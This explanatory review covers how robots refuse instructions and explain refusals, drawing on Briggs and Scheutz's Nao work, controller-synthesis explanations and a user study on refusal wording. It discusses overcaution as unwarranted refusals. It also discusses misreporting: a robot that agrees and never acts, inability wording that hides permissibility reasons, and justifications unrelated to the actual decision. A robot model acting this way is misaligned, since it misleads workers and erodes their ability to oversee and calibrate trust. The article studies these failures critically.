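# How robots should decline tasks and explain their refusals in shared workspaces

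## What it means for a robot to refuse a task

A robot refuses a task when it declines to carry out a person's instruction. Refusal is studied in human-robot interaction, the field that examines how people and robots communicate and work together. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is fairly little research on disobedient machines, but that researchers agree such machines are necessary. A robot that carries out every order will sooner or later carry out a mistaken or malicious one. Researchers still disagree about the grounds on which a robot may refuse and what it should tell the person who gave the order.

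Suppose a warehouse worker tells a mobile robot with an arm to put a crate down beside the loading door, and the robot answers, "I can't do that." If the arm is too weak for the crate, the worker can fetch a forklift. If the battery is low, the worker can wait or use another robot. If the spot is unsafe because people walk through it, the worker can choose a different one. If the robot takes such orders only from the shift supervisor, the worker has to find her. If the robot is halfway through unloading a lorry, the crate can wait ten minutes, unless it holds something urgent, which the worker would know and the robot might not. The robot's answer fits all of these situations, and a wrong guess can cause harm as well as delay. A worker who thinks the arm is too weak, when in fact the spot is dangerous, may well carry the crate there by hand.

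### Refusals and their lookalikes

A *refusal* is a robot's deliberate decision not to carry out a command it has understood. The decision is deliberate if the robot's software examines the command before acting on it and could have either accepted or rejected it, even if the robot has no will of its own.

A robot can refuse an instruction only if it has understood it. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against mistaking behaviour that merely fails to conform for true disobedience, which requires some grasp of the instruction. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, make a related distinction using two terms from research on dialogue. In weak uptake the listener has understood what the speaker wants, and in strong uptake the listener has also accepted it. A robot that refuses has reached weak uptake but not strong uptake. If forklift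 noise makes a robot mishear an order to move a crate, it has not reached weak uptake, so its failure to move the crate is not a refusal.

A failed attempt is also different from a refusal. For example, a robot may grip a crate and put it back when its motors stall. It accepted the task, even if it then says the same "I can't do that" as a robot that never tried.

A robot that declines a task because it lacks the ability can still be refusing, since it can usually choose whether to *try*. That choice matters because a robot that tries to lift a crate that is too heavy could drop it on someone's foot. Slavkovik and colleagues partly accept the opposing view that the robot has nothing to decide. They describe a household robot with an empty battery and another that has to make a sandwich in a house without food, and remark that such a machine does not really have a choice. *Why and How Robots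 Should Say ‘No’*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, counts declining for lack of ability as a proper and uncontroversial rejection, because a robot that attempted tasks beyond its capacity would make a poor teammate. It attributes the unease about robots that refuse to the other possible reasons for refusing.

In a *protective stop*, a robot's safety system automatically halts its motion, regardless of the task or who ordered it. If someone steps in front of the robot while it carries the crate, the safety system stops the wheels. The robot has not refused the task, because the stop did not involve weighing the command, and it may finish the job once the person has moved away.

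A robot also isn't refusing when it asks for clarification, since a question like "Which crate?" leaves the task open. Briggs and colleagues advise caution about using such questions as a soft way of declining. They cite what they call preliminary evidence, from earlier work by their co-authors Williams and Jackson, that a robot may badly influence the person asking and bystanders if it asks for clarification about an inappropriate request instead of rejecting it outright.

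The last case is silent non-performance, in which the robot says "okay", or says nothing, and never does the task. Slavkovik and colleagues retell an example from the AI researchers Cohen and Levesque, in which a household robot called Willie agrees to bring a beer, then explains twenty minutes later that it decided to do something else. Willie's owner could have walked to the fridge, but waited because the robot had agreed. Briggs and colleagues add that when a robot appears to accept improper requests and then never acts on them, this raises the question of whether it is deceiving people. It also gives people a false impression of the robot, and they may stop trusting it once they find out.

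### Four kinds of reason

An *inability reason* is that the robot lacks the knowledge, strength, parts, power or materials for the task. Some studies call this capacity information. The weak arm and the low battery are examples, and so is the empty fridge, although nothing is wrong with the robot in that case.

A robot refuses for a *permissibility reason*, which some studies call normative information, when it could do the task but judges it unsafe, wrong, unlawful or against a rule. The standard comparison, which Reuth Mirsky uses in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), is a guide dog trained to disobey clearly unsafe commands from its handler. In a robotic version from Slavkovik and colleagues, a blind owner tells a robot guide dog to go when the light is green, but a driver is about to run a red light.

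A robot has an *authority reason* to refuse a command when the speaker is not entitled to give it. Briggs and colleagues imagine a passer-by who says "Please follow me" to somebody else's robot, and the robot follows. The request itself is harmless, but the robot is mistaken in treating a stranger as someone it has to obey.

A robot has a *priority reason* to refuse a task when it has more important work to do now, or when another agent is responsible for the task. In one of Slavkovik and colleagues' cases, a patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. In another, a cleaning robot leaves a spill because a different robot is scheduled to clean that floor.

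Researchers also classify refusals in other ways. Briggs and Scheutz use five conditions that a command must meet before the robot accepts it. Classifications differ most in where they put safety. Slavkovik and colleagues group the guide-dog case with the empty battery, as refusals that evidence about the world can support, and keep norms such as law and ethics separate. Briggs and Scheutz treat an unsafe action as one the robot is permitted not to perform, which puts safety among the norms. Their grouping seems more useful for the worker beside the loading door, because a robot that refuses over danger or a prohibition might still be able to do the task, so somebody might want to argue with it, whereas arguing is pointless when the task is impossible, as with the empty fridge.

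The line between inability and permissibility reasons is not always sharp. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a benchmark for training robots to refuse. In one example, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above the robot's rated capacity, and one possible response is to lift it anyway and risk dropping it. The motors may therefore be strong enough, and the rating marks the limit of safe lifting. If so, "I can't lift that" is a permissibility reason worded as an inability reason.

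### Why "I can't" covers all four

Linguists call words such as "can", "must" and "have to" modals, and a single modal can express many kinds of necessity or possibility. The encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* gives examples with "have to": hospital visitors have to leave by six because of a regulation, a person has to sneeze because of the state of their nose, and a traveller has to take a taxi to get home in time. "Cannot" is just as flexible. When a robot says "I cannot", the listener has to infer the unstated reason, which could be the limits of its arm, the site rules, who is asking, or the lorry it is unloading.

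Ordinary speech does not clearly separate being unable from being unwilling. CARLA, a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, lists "I can't" and "I won't" under the same heading, "negative willingness/ability", in the classification of refusals it publishes. People manage despite this ambiguity because they usually know a good deal about one another. A worker can see roughly how strong a colleague is and knows who the colleague's boss is, but a robot's strength and who is in charge of it are much less visible.

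Briggs and colleagues give a good example, though they use it to make a point about dialogue in general. In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury send a robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium, and it ends up circling the deposit, caught between the order and the danger to itself. Briggs and colleagues rewrite the scene so that the robot can talk. Speedy says it "cannot" retrieve the selenium because of caustic vapours. One engineer asks whether it would be unable to finish the task if it tried. Speedy answers that it would probably finish but would probably be damaged. The engineer explains that the crew may die without the selenium, and the robot goes. If the engineer hadn't asked what "cannot" meant, he would have started looking for another robot, not knowing that Speedy was only reporting a risk of damage.

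Tentative evidence suggests that people do take a robot's refusal to mean that it can't do the task. In an experiment by Briggs and Scheutz, participants told a small humanoid robot to knock down a tower of drink cans that it had apparently just built. The robot protested, but would obey if they kept repeating the order. About half of them left the tower standing. In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No* (2016), Briggs said that follow-up work was starting to suggest that people's responses depended on what they inferred about the robot's capabilities and the social situation. Some participants, he said, may have concluded from the repeated protests that the robot couldn't do the task, and stopped asking. If so, they gave up when the robot would still have obeyed. Briggs also offered other explanations, and said that the team was still trying to distinguish between them.

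A robot can make a refusal more useful by offering a safer or feasible alternative. This is called a *constructive refusal*. For the overloaded crate, the robot in *When Robots Say No* says it cannot lift the load safely but can bring a dolly. The supervisor may never learn whether strength or safety was the obstacle, and may not need to know to move the crate, but the distinction will matter again when no dolly is available.

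### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

A robot can give an *explanation* of what caused its refusal or a *justification* of why refusing was right. For example, "My camera detected people beside the door" is an explanation, while "People use that door as a way out, and a crate there could trap them" is a justification. Slavkovik and colleagues hold that a justification must also show why a different decision would not have been possible. For tasks that turn out not to be feasible, they ask for a simpler *account*, a trace of what the robot tried and observed.

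An explanation can be true without justifying the action it explains. Slavkovik and colleagues imagine a driverless car that runs a stop sign and, when the passenger asks why, replies that its driving is optimised for efficiency. The reply may be accurate, but it gives the passenger no reason to think the car did the right thing.

In the reverse failure, which is harder to spot, a robot might offer an excellent justification that had no part in its decision. For example, it might cite the fire rules when it actually stopped because it could not find the crate. In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) propose designing robots so that their explanations track their actual decision-making and the principles they cite are the ones that determined what they did. Briggs and colleagues argue that a robot that learns good conduct purely from examples of human behaviour or preferences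 has no explicit principles to appeal to, and so cannot on its own justify what it does. It might still produce a sentence that sounds like a justification, which would leave the listener worse off.

### Trust and override

*Calibrated trust* is reliance on a robot that matches how reliable it is. Workers can miss the mark in either direction, by leaving a robot to do things it does badly or by doing themselves what it would have done well. Refusals feed into this, since they are among the few occasions on which a robot reports its own limits. If the robot blames its arm when a site rule was the obstacle, the worker learns something false about the arm and may stop giving it heavy crates. People also have to decide how far to believe the refusals themselves. An *unwarranted refusal* is a refusal of a task that was in fact feasible, safe and permitted, and after enough of these a sensible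 worker will start to discount the warranted ones. (A refusal on grounds of priority needs a further test, namely whether the other work really was more important.)

An *override* is a person's instruction to carry out a task despite the robot's refusal. Whether repeating the order more loudly counts as one depends on the robot's design. An override differs from supplying a fact that removes the objection, such as that the corridor by the loading door is closed today, because in an override the objection stands and the person decides to go ahead anyway. No one can override a real inability, whatever their rank. The wording of a refusal therefore matters a great deal for control, because a worker who hears "I'm not able to" has no reason to think that there is anything to override. When the robot refuses for any other reason, Slavkovik and colleagues let the person's right to insist depend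 on that reason and on who would bear the harm.

### What a shared workspace changes

A person alone with a household robot carries much of the risk of a bad order, but in a warehouse or on a hospital ward the risk often falls on people who took no part in the conversation. Slavkovik and colleagues treat danger to others more strictly than danger to the user because nearby workers cannot consent to a risk or call off the task as the operator can.

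A robot in a shared workspace also takes orders from several people, each of whom knows only part of its duties. Briggs and colleagues describe a care home resident who asks a robot to come and help in her room when it is supposed to stay available in the common area. She has done nothing wrong by asking, and if the robot said only "I can't," she would think that it was broken or that it does not help residents. Others who overhear may also draw conclusions about what the robot can do and whom it obeys.

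A robot and a worker may each have information the other lacks. The robot may detect a person behind a stack of pallets whom the worker cannot see, while the worker knows that the crate holds medicine needed this afternoon. The robot might be right to refuse based on what it has detected and still be wrong about what should happen. Its explanation is then the main way for the two to combine their information.

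Three questions therefore apply to any robot that declines a task: what reason it gave, if any, whether that was the true reason, and what the listener could do with it. A robot can fail to give the true reason even if nobody designed it to mislead. The program that Briggs and Scheutz built says only "Sorry, I cannot do that" when it finds no specific cause for a failure. The listener might fetch a forklift, find the supervisor, choose another spot, wait or insist, but even a true reason may not show which to do. "Torque limit exceeded on joint four" may be accurate, and the worker with the crate still does not know whether to call a technician or take out half the contents.

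## A robot told to walk off a table: checking a command and finding the reason

Before a robot can explain a refusal, its software has to find the reason for it. In 2015 Briggs and Scheutz wrote that no robot architecture could yet do this for every kind of reason. Robots were so limited that most systems had only needed to explain refusals caused by a lack of knowledge or ability. Their attempt runs on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and is part of DIARC, a software framework that connects a robot's language, stored facts, sensors and actions. In their demonstration, a person tells the Nao to walk forward when there is no surface ahead to support it.

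### Five conditions for accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz list five conditions for accepting a command to do X, each in the form of a question:

1. *Knowledge*: does the robot know how to do X?
2. *Capacity*: is it physically able to do X now, and is it normally able to?
3. *Goal priority and timing*: is it able to do X right now?
4. *Social role and obligation*: does its social role oblige it to do X?
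5. *Normative permissibility*: would doing X violate any normative principle?

If a robot fails the knowledge or capacity condition, its reason for refusing is inability. The other three conditions correspond to priority, authority and permissibility reasons. Knowledge and capacity are worth separating because they have different remedies. Someone can teach a robot an unfamiliar task, but a broken arm has to be repaired. The two questions under capacity also lead to different remedies. A worker can ask again once a jammed gripper is fixed, but asking again won't help if the robot was never strong enough.

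The priority condition is also phrased as whether the robot is "able" to do X. If a designer turned these questions directly into spoken refusals, the robot would say "I am not able to" both when a motor was dead and when its schedule was full.

The knowledge condition is more complicated if the robot can learn. Briggs and Scheutz say such a robot should also consider whether it could learn the task, who could teach it, and whether the lesson would take longer than the person expects the whole task to take. They leave these questions to future work.

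### The rule for taking on a goal

When someone gives the Nao an order, its language software records that the person wants a certain result, such as the robot having moved forward one metre. This record doesn't commit the robot to anything. The robot takes on the result as a goal only if the following rule applies:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the agent, in this case the robot, and φ is the result the person wants. The expression obl(α, φ) means that the robot is obligated to bring that result about, and per(α, ¬φ) means that it is permitted to leave it undone. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if the left side holds, so does the right". So if the robot is obligated to do something and not permitted to leave it undone, it adopts the goal of doing it.

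Obligations come from roles, and one role is enough to create an obligation. The robot is obligated to do what its supervisor wants, unless the goal is reserved for an administrator, in which case the administrator's wishes create the obligation. In a warehouse, a supervisor might be able to send the robot for a crate, while only an administrator could change its speed limit. A passer-by holds neither role, so their order creates no obligation and the robot doesn't adopt the goal. Briggs and Scheutz also recorded a demonstration of a robot refusing on these grounds.

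In this example, permission to refuse comes from one principle, that any agent may decline to bring about an unsafe result. A result is unsafe if bringing it about could harm any agent, including the robot. Under a further rule, moving one metre forward could harm the robot if there is no support ahead and the robot knows of no exception.

In practice this permission works as a ban. The safety principle only permits the robot to leave an unsafe action undone, but under the rule for goals, the robot does not adopt a goal when it has that permission. The rules don't weigh the possible harm against the importance of the order, and the word "possibly" sets no minimum for how likely the harm must be. This is stricter than what Scheutz and Briggs later recommended in the rewritten Asimov story, where Speedy sets off into the caustic vapours once he hears that the crew may die. Under the 2015 rules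 he could not change his mind, because the urgency of the mission does not make the damage any less possible.

The rules are also lax in places, because safety is their only principle. Briggs and colleagues imagine a contractor asking a robot for one more floor plank and the robot ripping a board off the neighbour's fence. They use the case to show that a robot needs some understanding of property. The 2015 rules would give a robot that took orders from the contractor no reason not to take the board, unless someone was likely to get hurt.

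### One missing floor, two refusals

The software handles each utterance in four steps. It first checks whether the speaker wants the robot to do something. It then looks for a stored script that would achieve the result, and if there is none, the robot says, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that." If a script exists, the software applies the rule for goals, and the robot refuses if no goal follows. Otherwise, the software starts the script and checks whether the goal has failed. The robot says "Okay" only if the order passes every check.

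In the demonstration, the person first tells the Nao to sit down and then to stand up, and it does both. In Briggs and colleagues' retelling, the robot is on an office desk. The person then says, "Walk forward."

The robot has a script for walking, the speaker has authority over it, and none of its stored facts suggests any danger, so it adopts the goal. To look for hazards, the script switches on the robot's sonar, which detects objects and surfaces by their echoes. The sonar finds no support in front of the robot. The goal manager, which runs scripts, marks the goal as failed and stores the facts that there is no support ahead and that this is why the goal failed. The dialogue component finds the reason for the failure among the stored facts and produces the sentence "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

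The person repeats the order. This time, the robot has already stored the fact that the support is missing. From that fact and the rules above, the software can prove that walking forward might harm the robot and is therefore unsafe, so the robot may decline the order. The order doesn't become a goal, and the script never starts. The dialogue component searches for what prevented the goal, finds that it can prove the action is unsafe, and has the robot say, "But, it is unsafe."

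The person says, "I will catch you," and the robot answers, "Okay." When the person gives the order a third time, the Nao walks. The rule about walking allows for an exception, and the promise apparently satisfies it. Briggs and Scheutz end their commentary at the second refusal, but the later retelling adds that with this new information, the robot's reasoning no longer indicates potential harm.

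Neither account explains why the sonar check, which stopped the first attempt, did not stop this one, even though the edge of the desk was still there. The script must have either skipped the check or taken the promise into account, and anyone building the system for a warehouse would need to know which.

The robot gave two kinds of reason for its two refusals, although nothing on the desk had changed between them. The sentence about missing support has the form of an inability reason, since it begins with "I cannot", but Briggs and Scheutz present the scene as a robot rejecting a command "it is perfectly capable of carrying out". The sentence about safety is a permissibility reason. The reasons differ because the software detected the missing support while running a script the first time, and found it among its stored facts the second time. If the fact had been stored from the start, the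 robot would have given the safety reason the first time.

"No support ahead" identifies a problem that a person could fix or dispute, but leaves open whether the robot is unable to take the step or is declining to. "Unsafe" shows that the robot has made a judgement, but doesn't say what the danger is or who is in danger. The person at the desk heard both sentences and could make a sensible offer. In a shared workspace, one worker might well hear about the edge and leave, and the next hear only that the task is unsafe. After the first attempt, the robot knew enough to avoid this by saying that it is able to walk forward but might fall, because there is no support ahead.

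### Reasons that the order of checks can hide

The software stops at the first check that an order fails, and the robot reports only that failure. Suppose a visitor to the warehouse tells a robot of this design to switch off the smoke alarms. The robot has no script for that, so it says it does not know how. This is true, but it leaves out that the visitor has no authority to give the order and that obeying it would be dangerous. The visitor and anyone nearby learn only that the robot lacks the skill. If the robot also followed the advice to consider whether it could learn the task and from whom, it might ask the visitor to teach it.

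A safety objection can also hide a physical one. The robot applies its rule for goals before it starts a script, and it discovers physical problems only by starting one. If it already knows that lifting a crate is unsafe, it says so and never finds out that its arm is also too weak. A worker who removes the danger then gets a second refusal. This fault seems less serious than the one with the smoke alarms, because the worker only loses some time, while the visitor leaves with a false idea of what the robot would be willing to do.

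Two reasons for refusing can apply at once, even within the rule for goals. An unsafe order from a stranger creates no obligation, and the robot would have permission to ignore the order even if there were one. Briggs and Scheutz don't say which reason the robot would give.

Even when a task is unfamiliar, the software could check safety and authority too, collect everything that fails, and only then decide what to say. One argument for checking knowledge first is that a robot often can't predict what an action will do unless it knows what the action involves. It may also seem pointless to look for harm in something the robot can't do. But the safety rule applies to the result the person wants, however the robot might achieve it, and the authority check requires only the speaker's role and whether the goal is a reserved one. Experiments could test whether people would rather hear one reason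 or both.

### "I will catch you"

The robot accepts the promise on the speaker's word. The published rules include no test of whether the person is close enough to catch a falling Nao or intends to. A promise is also a rather weak fact to rely on, because it is about what somebody will do later.

*Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately* describes a similar, later demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz. A Nao robot called Shafer declines to walk straight ahead. The person tells it that "the obstacle is not solid", and Shafer says "Okay" and walks when told to. (Shafer's objection is missing support in the transcript but an obstacle in the commentary. The person's reply only makes sense for the obstacle.) Shafer accepts the person's word about the present state of the world, even though it had just objected based on its own sensor readings.

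Robots should take account of what people tell them. A worker often does know that a corridor is closed or that the box in the way is empty, and a robot that stuck to its first assessment would be a nuisance. But the published design has no test for whose word to accept, or about what. Its rules check a speaker's role when the speaker wants something done, but not when the speaker states a fact. Under these rules, a passer-by whose orders the robot would refuse could still persuade it to drop a safety objection to somebody else's order. Anyone could in effect override the robot this way, without any check on whether they have the right to.

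*Why robots need to be able to say no*, an article on Robohub, shows how easily trusting someone to catch something could go wrong. A child pretends to play catch with a robot and then ducks, so the ball flies out of an open window. It may land harmlessly in the yard, or it may make a driver swerve. The child's open hands give the robot about the same evidence of a catch as the promise from the person beside the desk to catch the robot.

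Briggs and colleagues seem to underrate this difficulty. They argue for robots that object partly because an objection could protect the owner's property when a malicious person orders the robot off a cliff. But that person could also falsely promise to catch it. They also say that if the contractor had explicitly asked for a plank from the fence next door, the robot could have taken this as implicit consent. But the fence belongs to the neighbour, so the robot would be relying on permission that the contractor may have no right to give.

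In the desk scene, the robot itself is at risk, and if it guesses wrong, its owner has to pay for a repair. If designers allowed the same room for exceptions in rules about harm to bystanders, saying "he'll move out of the way" would be enough to start a robot carrying a load. A robot should check some statements with its sensors before acting on them, and the case for checking grows with the harm a false statement could do to someone outside the conversation.

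### Hand-written explanations and later versions

The 2015 system's designers hand-wrote the cases that turn a failed check into a sentence, though they say they would prefer a more general mechanism. One advantage of hand-writing them is that each specific sentence is tied to a check that did block the order, which is roughly what Arnold and colleagues ask for when they want a robot's explanations to follow its actual decision-making. But somebody has to foresee every case. A designer who added a rule about property would also need to write a sentence about it.

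Briggs and Scheutz also ran no user study. They call their videos proof-of-concept demonstrations and describe the tests they hoped to run. In one, people online would judge how appropriate, helpful and informative the software's answers were in simulated situations, such as when a robot is busy or has broken arms. In another, people would command the robot in person in the task with the drink-can towers. The earlier experiments with those towers can't substitute for these tests, because a hidden human operator controlled the robots and the robots made no moral decisions of their own. The desk scene therefore shows that software can find a fitting reason in a few prepared situations, but whether listeners would understand the reason or act on it correctly is untested.

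The later paper with Shafer indirectly improves on "I can't" by dealing with requests phrased as questions. "Can you get me a coffee?" is literally a question about ability, but people normally use it to ask for coffee. Briggs and Scheutz point out that if the robot answers "Sorry, I am not permitted to serve coffee", the person still doesn't know whether it is able to. Their software therefore answers the literal question first and the request second, and joins the two with "but" if the answers differ. A busy robot asked for a glass of water would say, "Yes. But now I am busy with a higher priority task." The listener then knows that the robot is able to fetch water and why it isn't doing so now.

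The method has exceptions, since a person who asks "Would you mind getting off my foot?" wants the robot to move before it discusses its feelings. A larger weakness is that the robot separates ability from the other reasons only if the person asks about ability. Shafer still answers a plain order, "Go straight please", with "I cannot do that". This suggests that it is unable to move forward, although the facts its designers loaded at the start include one that would have cleared up the ambiguity, namely that Shafer can move forward one metre.

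Shafer also says "Okay" as soon as its script is running, then corrects itself if the script fails. The delay before the correction is harmless in a laboratory, but on a warehouse floor the worker may have turned away by then, believing the robot is doing the task.

Four aims guide the choice of answer in this paper: correctness, informativeness, brevity and politeness. These aims can conflict. Briggs and Scheutz would like a robot to work out its answers to both the question and the request, then pick a reply based on which aims matter most in the situation. A robot might favour politeness as a museum guide and brevity in a dedicated work team. They had not built this, and knew of no dialogue system that did it.

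Briggs and colleagues describe an algorithm that could help a robot phrase its refusals. It generates several candidate sentences for what the robot wants to convey and ranks them separately on each criterion, such as politeness. It then merges the rankings, weighting each criterion according to the situation and the robot's goals. How to set the weights is an open question, but the robot might learn them from complaints ("That was rude!") or from how others speak in similar settings. The algorithm does not rank reasons for refusing. It could find the politest wording of "I don't know how to switch off the smoke alarms", but it would not discover that the visitor lacked authority. The review also concedes that current methods of moral reasoning cannot always identify the precise rationale for rejecting a command.

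### Explaining why no plan would work

Other researchers look for the reason in the instructions themselves, before the robot moves. In *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013) built a system that takes instructions in ordinary English and tries to construct a controller guaranteed to satisfy them. A controller is the program that decides what the robot does from moment to moment. If no such controller can exist, the system briefly explains why to the user. In *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, Lignos, Raman and colleagues later extended the system and described how it works.

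The system translates the instructions into linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating that something must always hold or must eventually happen. Suppose a user says "Don't go to the kitchen", "Visit the kitchen" and "Always activate your camera". No controller can satisfy all three. The system reports that the two kitchen instructions conflict and omits the camera instruction, which is unrelated.

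One of its methods for finding the conflict removes the standing requirements one at a time and tests whether the goal has become achievable. If it has, that requirement is part of the conflict, and the system puts it back. Otherwise, the system leaves it out for good. The remaining set is minimal, meaning that dropping any one of its requirements would make the goal achievable. There may be other conflicts, so a user who resolves this one may then find another.

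A hospital example shows the value of this more clearly. The robot must not use its camera in any restricted area, must avoid the lounge, must start in the central hall, and must always keep its camera on. Every area is restricted except the lounge, a closet and the kitchen. The system names all four instructions as the cause of the conflict. The ban on the lounge matters because the lounge is the only unrestricted area the robot could enter directly from the hall, so without the ban it could go there with its camera on. The starting point matters because a robot that began in the closet could stay there and film. A person reading the four instructions could easily miss both points.

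A privacy rule and a ban on entering a room block this task, while the robot's wheels and camera work fine. These are permissibility reasons, but the system treats every instruction as binding, so it reports the task as "unachievable", which sounds like inability. The user can at least see this because the system identifies the sentences responsible, which the Nao does not do when it answers "unsafe".

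The system treats the privacy rule and the order to keep filming as equals, so it does not show which should give way. The hospital example also does not cover who would be entitled to withdraw either one. A nurse who wanted the camera on might delete the privacy rule because that was the quickest way to clear the error. The Nao's rules do distinguish between a supervisor and an administrator, but the robot could not have used them to work out why the lounge mattered. A robot in a real hospital would need some way to check a person's authority and some way to find the reason for a conflict.

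Lignos and colleagues also separate tasks that are certain to fail from tasks that could fail under some conditions. A robot can't patrol two areas with no route between them. If a door connects the areas, the robot can patrol both while the door is open, but someone could close it, so the system can't guarantee the patrol and rejects the task. In such cases it offers the user a game in which the user plays the robot and the computer plays the surroundings, which shows the user how the robot could get stuck. A worker who knows that the door stays open all day may consider this refusal unwarranted. The worker can tell the system so, but it then has to rely on the worker's word, much as the Nao did.

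This project included a user study, but it did not test the explanations for conflicts. Fourteen people used typed English to direct a simulated robot through a search-and-rescue mission, and the software understood 526 of the 559 commands that the researchers analysed, or 94.1 per cent. The researchers excluded another 69 commands for various reasons, including some that the robot could not perform in the scenario. A study of refusals would need those commands.

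A robot can be wrong when it says it is unable to do something, even if its software reports its own state accurately. In one of the misunderstandings, the system was told to walk and replied, "Sorry, but I don't know how to walk." The simulated robot could move, but nobody had linked the verb "walk" to the action that moved it. The participants tried "go" and "move" instead, and those worked. A less patient user might have believed the robot and done the work themselves.

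## A robot told to throw hot coffee: inability, wrongness or both

Some commands are both wrong and beyond the robot's abilities. The Nao on the desk would report whichever problem its software found first, but a designer could have a robot give the more important reason, or both. In *Stealing Is Wrong… and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) asked people which reply they preferred.

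Their paper opens with an imagined office scene. Alice has forgotten her computer and tells Pepper, a humanoid robot, to bring her Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess his password. Pepper's arms are too weak to carry a backpack, and helping her break into Bob's laptop would be wrong. If Pepper mentions only its arms, Alice may think it would help if it were stronger. If it mentions only the break-in, she may think it can carry backpacks. Giving both reasons prevents both mistakes but takes longer, and mentioning its weak arms might make the break-in seem less serious.

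### Nine commands and four replies

In the experiment's videos, a Nao stands between two actors, one awake and the other, Gabbie, asleep. The awake actor orders the robot to push a cup onto Gabbie, drop it on her or throw it at her. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, making nine commands in all. The action determines how hard the command is for the robot, and the contents determine how bad it would be for Gabbie. The researchers told participants beforehand that pushing would be "somewhat challenging" for the robot, picking things up "very difficult", and throwing "nearly impossible".

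The 97 participants were Americans recruited online. Each watched three of the nine commands. After each command they saw four replies, chose the one they preferred and briefly explained why. The replies were:

- *No reason*: "I cannot do that."
- *Permissibility reason*: the robot cannot do that because it would be rude and "kind of wrong" (empty cup), cause distress and be wrong (water), or cause harm and be "really wrong" (hot coffee).
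- *Inability reason*: the robot cannot do that because there is a 10, 50 or 100 per cent chance that it would fail to push, drop or throw the cup accurately.
- *Both*: the permissibility reason followed by the inability reason.

Every reply starts with "I cannot do that", even when the rest is about harm to Gabbie. The inability reason is also odd, because a 10 per cent chance of failing is a weak reason not to try. And since failing here means missing Gabbie, the robot talks as if hitting her would be a success. Some participants may have disliked this wording more than hearing about the robot's abilities.

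Hanson and colleagues tested four hypotheses about which reasons people want a robot to give when it refuses a command. People might want as much information as possible, and so always choose both inability and wrongness. They might want only the more serious problem, so the robot would cite the harm when told to push hot coffee onto Gabbie and the difficulty when told to throw an empty cup. They might always want to hear that the command is wrong, and hear about inability only when the task is very hard. Or they might always want to hear about inability, and hear about wrongness only in some cases.

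### What people chose

Of the 291 choices participants made, 132 were for the permissibility reason alone, 126 for both reasons, 13 for the inability reason alone and 20 for no reason. In 89 per cent of cases, they wanted the robot to say that the command was wrong. The table shows the same choices twice, first by action and then by contents.

| Command | No reason | Permissibility only | Inability only | Both |
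|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 8 | 47 | 5 | 37 |
| Drop | 7 | 40 | 3 | 47 |
| Throw | 5 | 45 | 5 | 42 |
| Empty cup | 8 | 42 | 5 | 42 |
| Water | 7 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| Hot coffee | 5 | 48 | 2 | 42 |

The participants noticed the differences between the commands. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of wrongness rose from 4.7 for the empty cup to 6.5 for the coffee, and their rating of the robot's ability fell from 4.2 for pushing to 2.0 for throwing. But their choice of reply hardly changed. Hanson and colleagues calculated that the choices were over 7,000 times more likely if severity made no difference than if it did. That figure may overstate the evidence, because the calculation seems to treat the choices as independent although each person made three.

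The results count against the hypotheses that people want only the more serious reason and that inability comes first. Hanson and colleagues consider the other two partly supported. That is generous to the hypothesis that people always want to hear about wrongness, because it also predicts that they will want to hear about inability when the task is very hard. Participants chose both reasons 37 times for pushing, 47 for dropping and 42 for throwing, which isn't much of a trend. Hanson and colleagues advise designers always to include wrongness and to include inability selectively, but their data don't show when to include it.

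### Two arguments about the coffee

People who preferred the permissibility reason alone often said it was the real reason. One wrote that the robot's throwing ability "should not be the decisive factor" in whether it throws liquid on unsuspecting people. If the robot would still refuse after somebody improved its aim, its aim is not the reason it refuses. Another participant thought ability might be relevant in other situations but wasn't in this one. Others liked the reply because it seemed more human and showed concern for Gabbie.

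Among those who preferred both reasons, some wanted the fullest explanation. One agreed that the permissibility reason mattered more, but thought people could oversee a robot better if it shared all of its reasoning. Another pointed out that someone might later ask the robot to throw something away, and would need to know that it can't throw accurately. Two hoped that mentioning the inability would stop people from making such requests again.

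The person who calls throwing ability irrelevant is explaining why the robot refused this command, while the person who brings up rubbish is preparing people for the next command. Both can be right, so the nearly even split might reflect different ideas of what a refusal is for as much as any disagreement about robots.

It is unclear how far the result applies to a workplace. Participants rated even the empty cup above the middle of the wrongness scale, whereas a worker and a robot may well disagree about whether an order is wrong. Participants also knew about the robot's abilities in advance, so they learned little from the inability reason, and someone meeting the robot for the first time might value it more. They were under no time pressure. Most importantly, Hanson and colleagues asked participants which reply they liked but did not measure whether a reply made them trust the robot, or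 what they would do after hearing it.

### Trust, blame and a cup out of reach

Malle and Phillips (2023) measured trust in robots facing moral dilemmas, where both acting and not acting may violate a norm. As Hanson and colleagues summarise the work, robots that justified their choice by a normative principle kept people's trust and received less blame, while robots that gave a correct causal explanation without a principle did not get this benefit. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (Phillips and Malle, 2025) reports three further experiments with 3,596 participants. Justifications again did more than mere explanations to reduce disapproval and restore trust, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the particular action but still credit it with the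 ability to make trustworthy decisions.

This suggests that giving an honest permissibility reason is less risky than designers might think. A supervisor can disagree with a robot's refusal and still think better of the robot for basing it on a principle, whereas "My arm is too weak" gives her no principle to agree or disagree with. The comparison is limited because these robots had violated a norm and needed to defend themselves, while few people would demand a defence from a robot that refused to scald a sleeping woman. The finding is more relevant to refusals that somebody resents.

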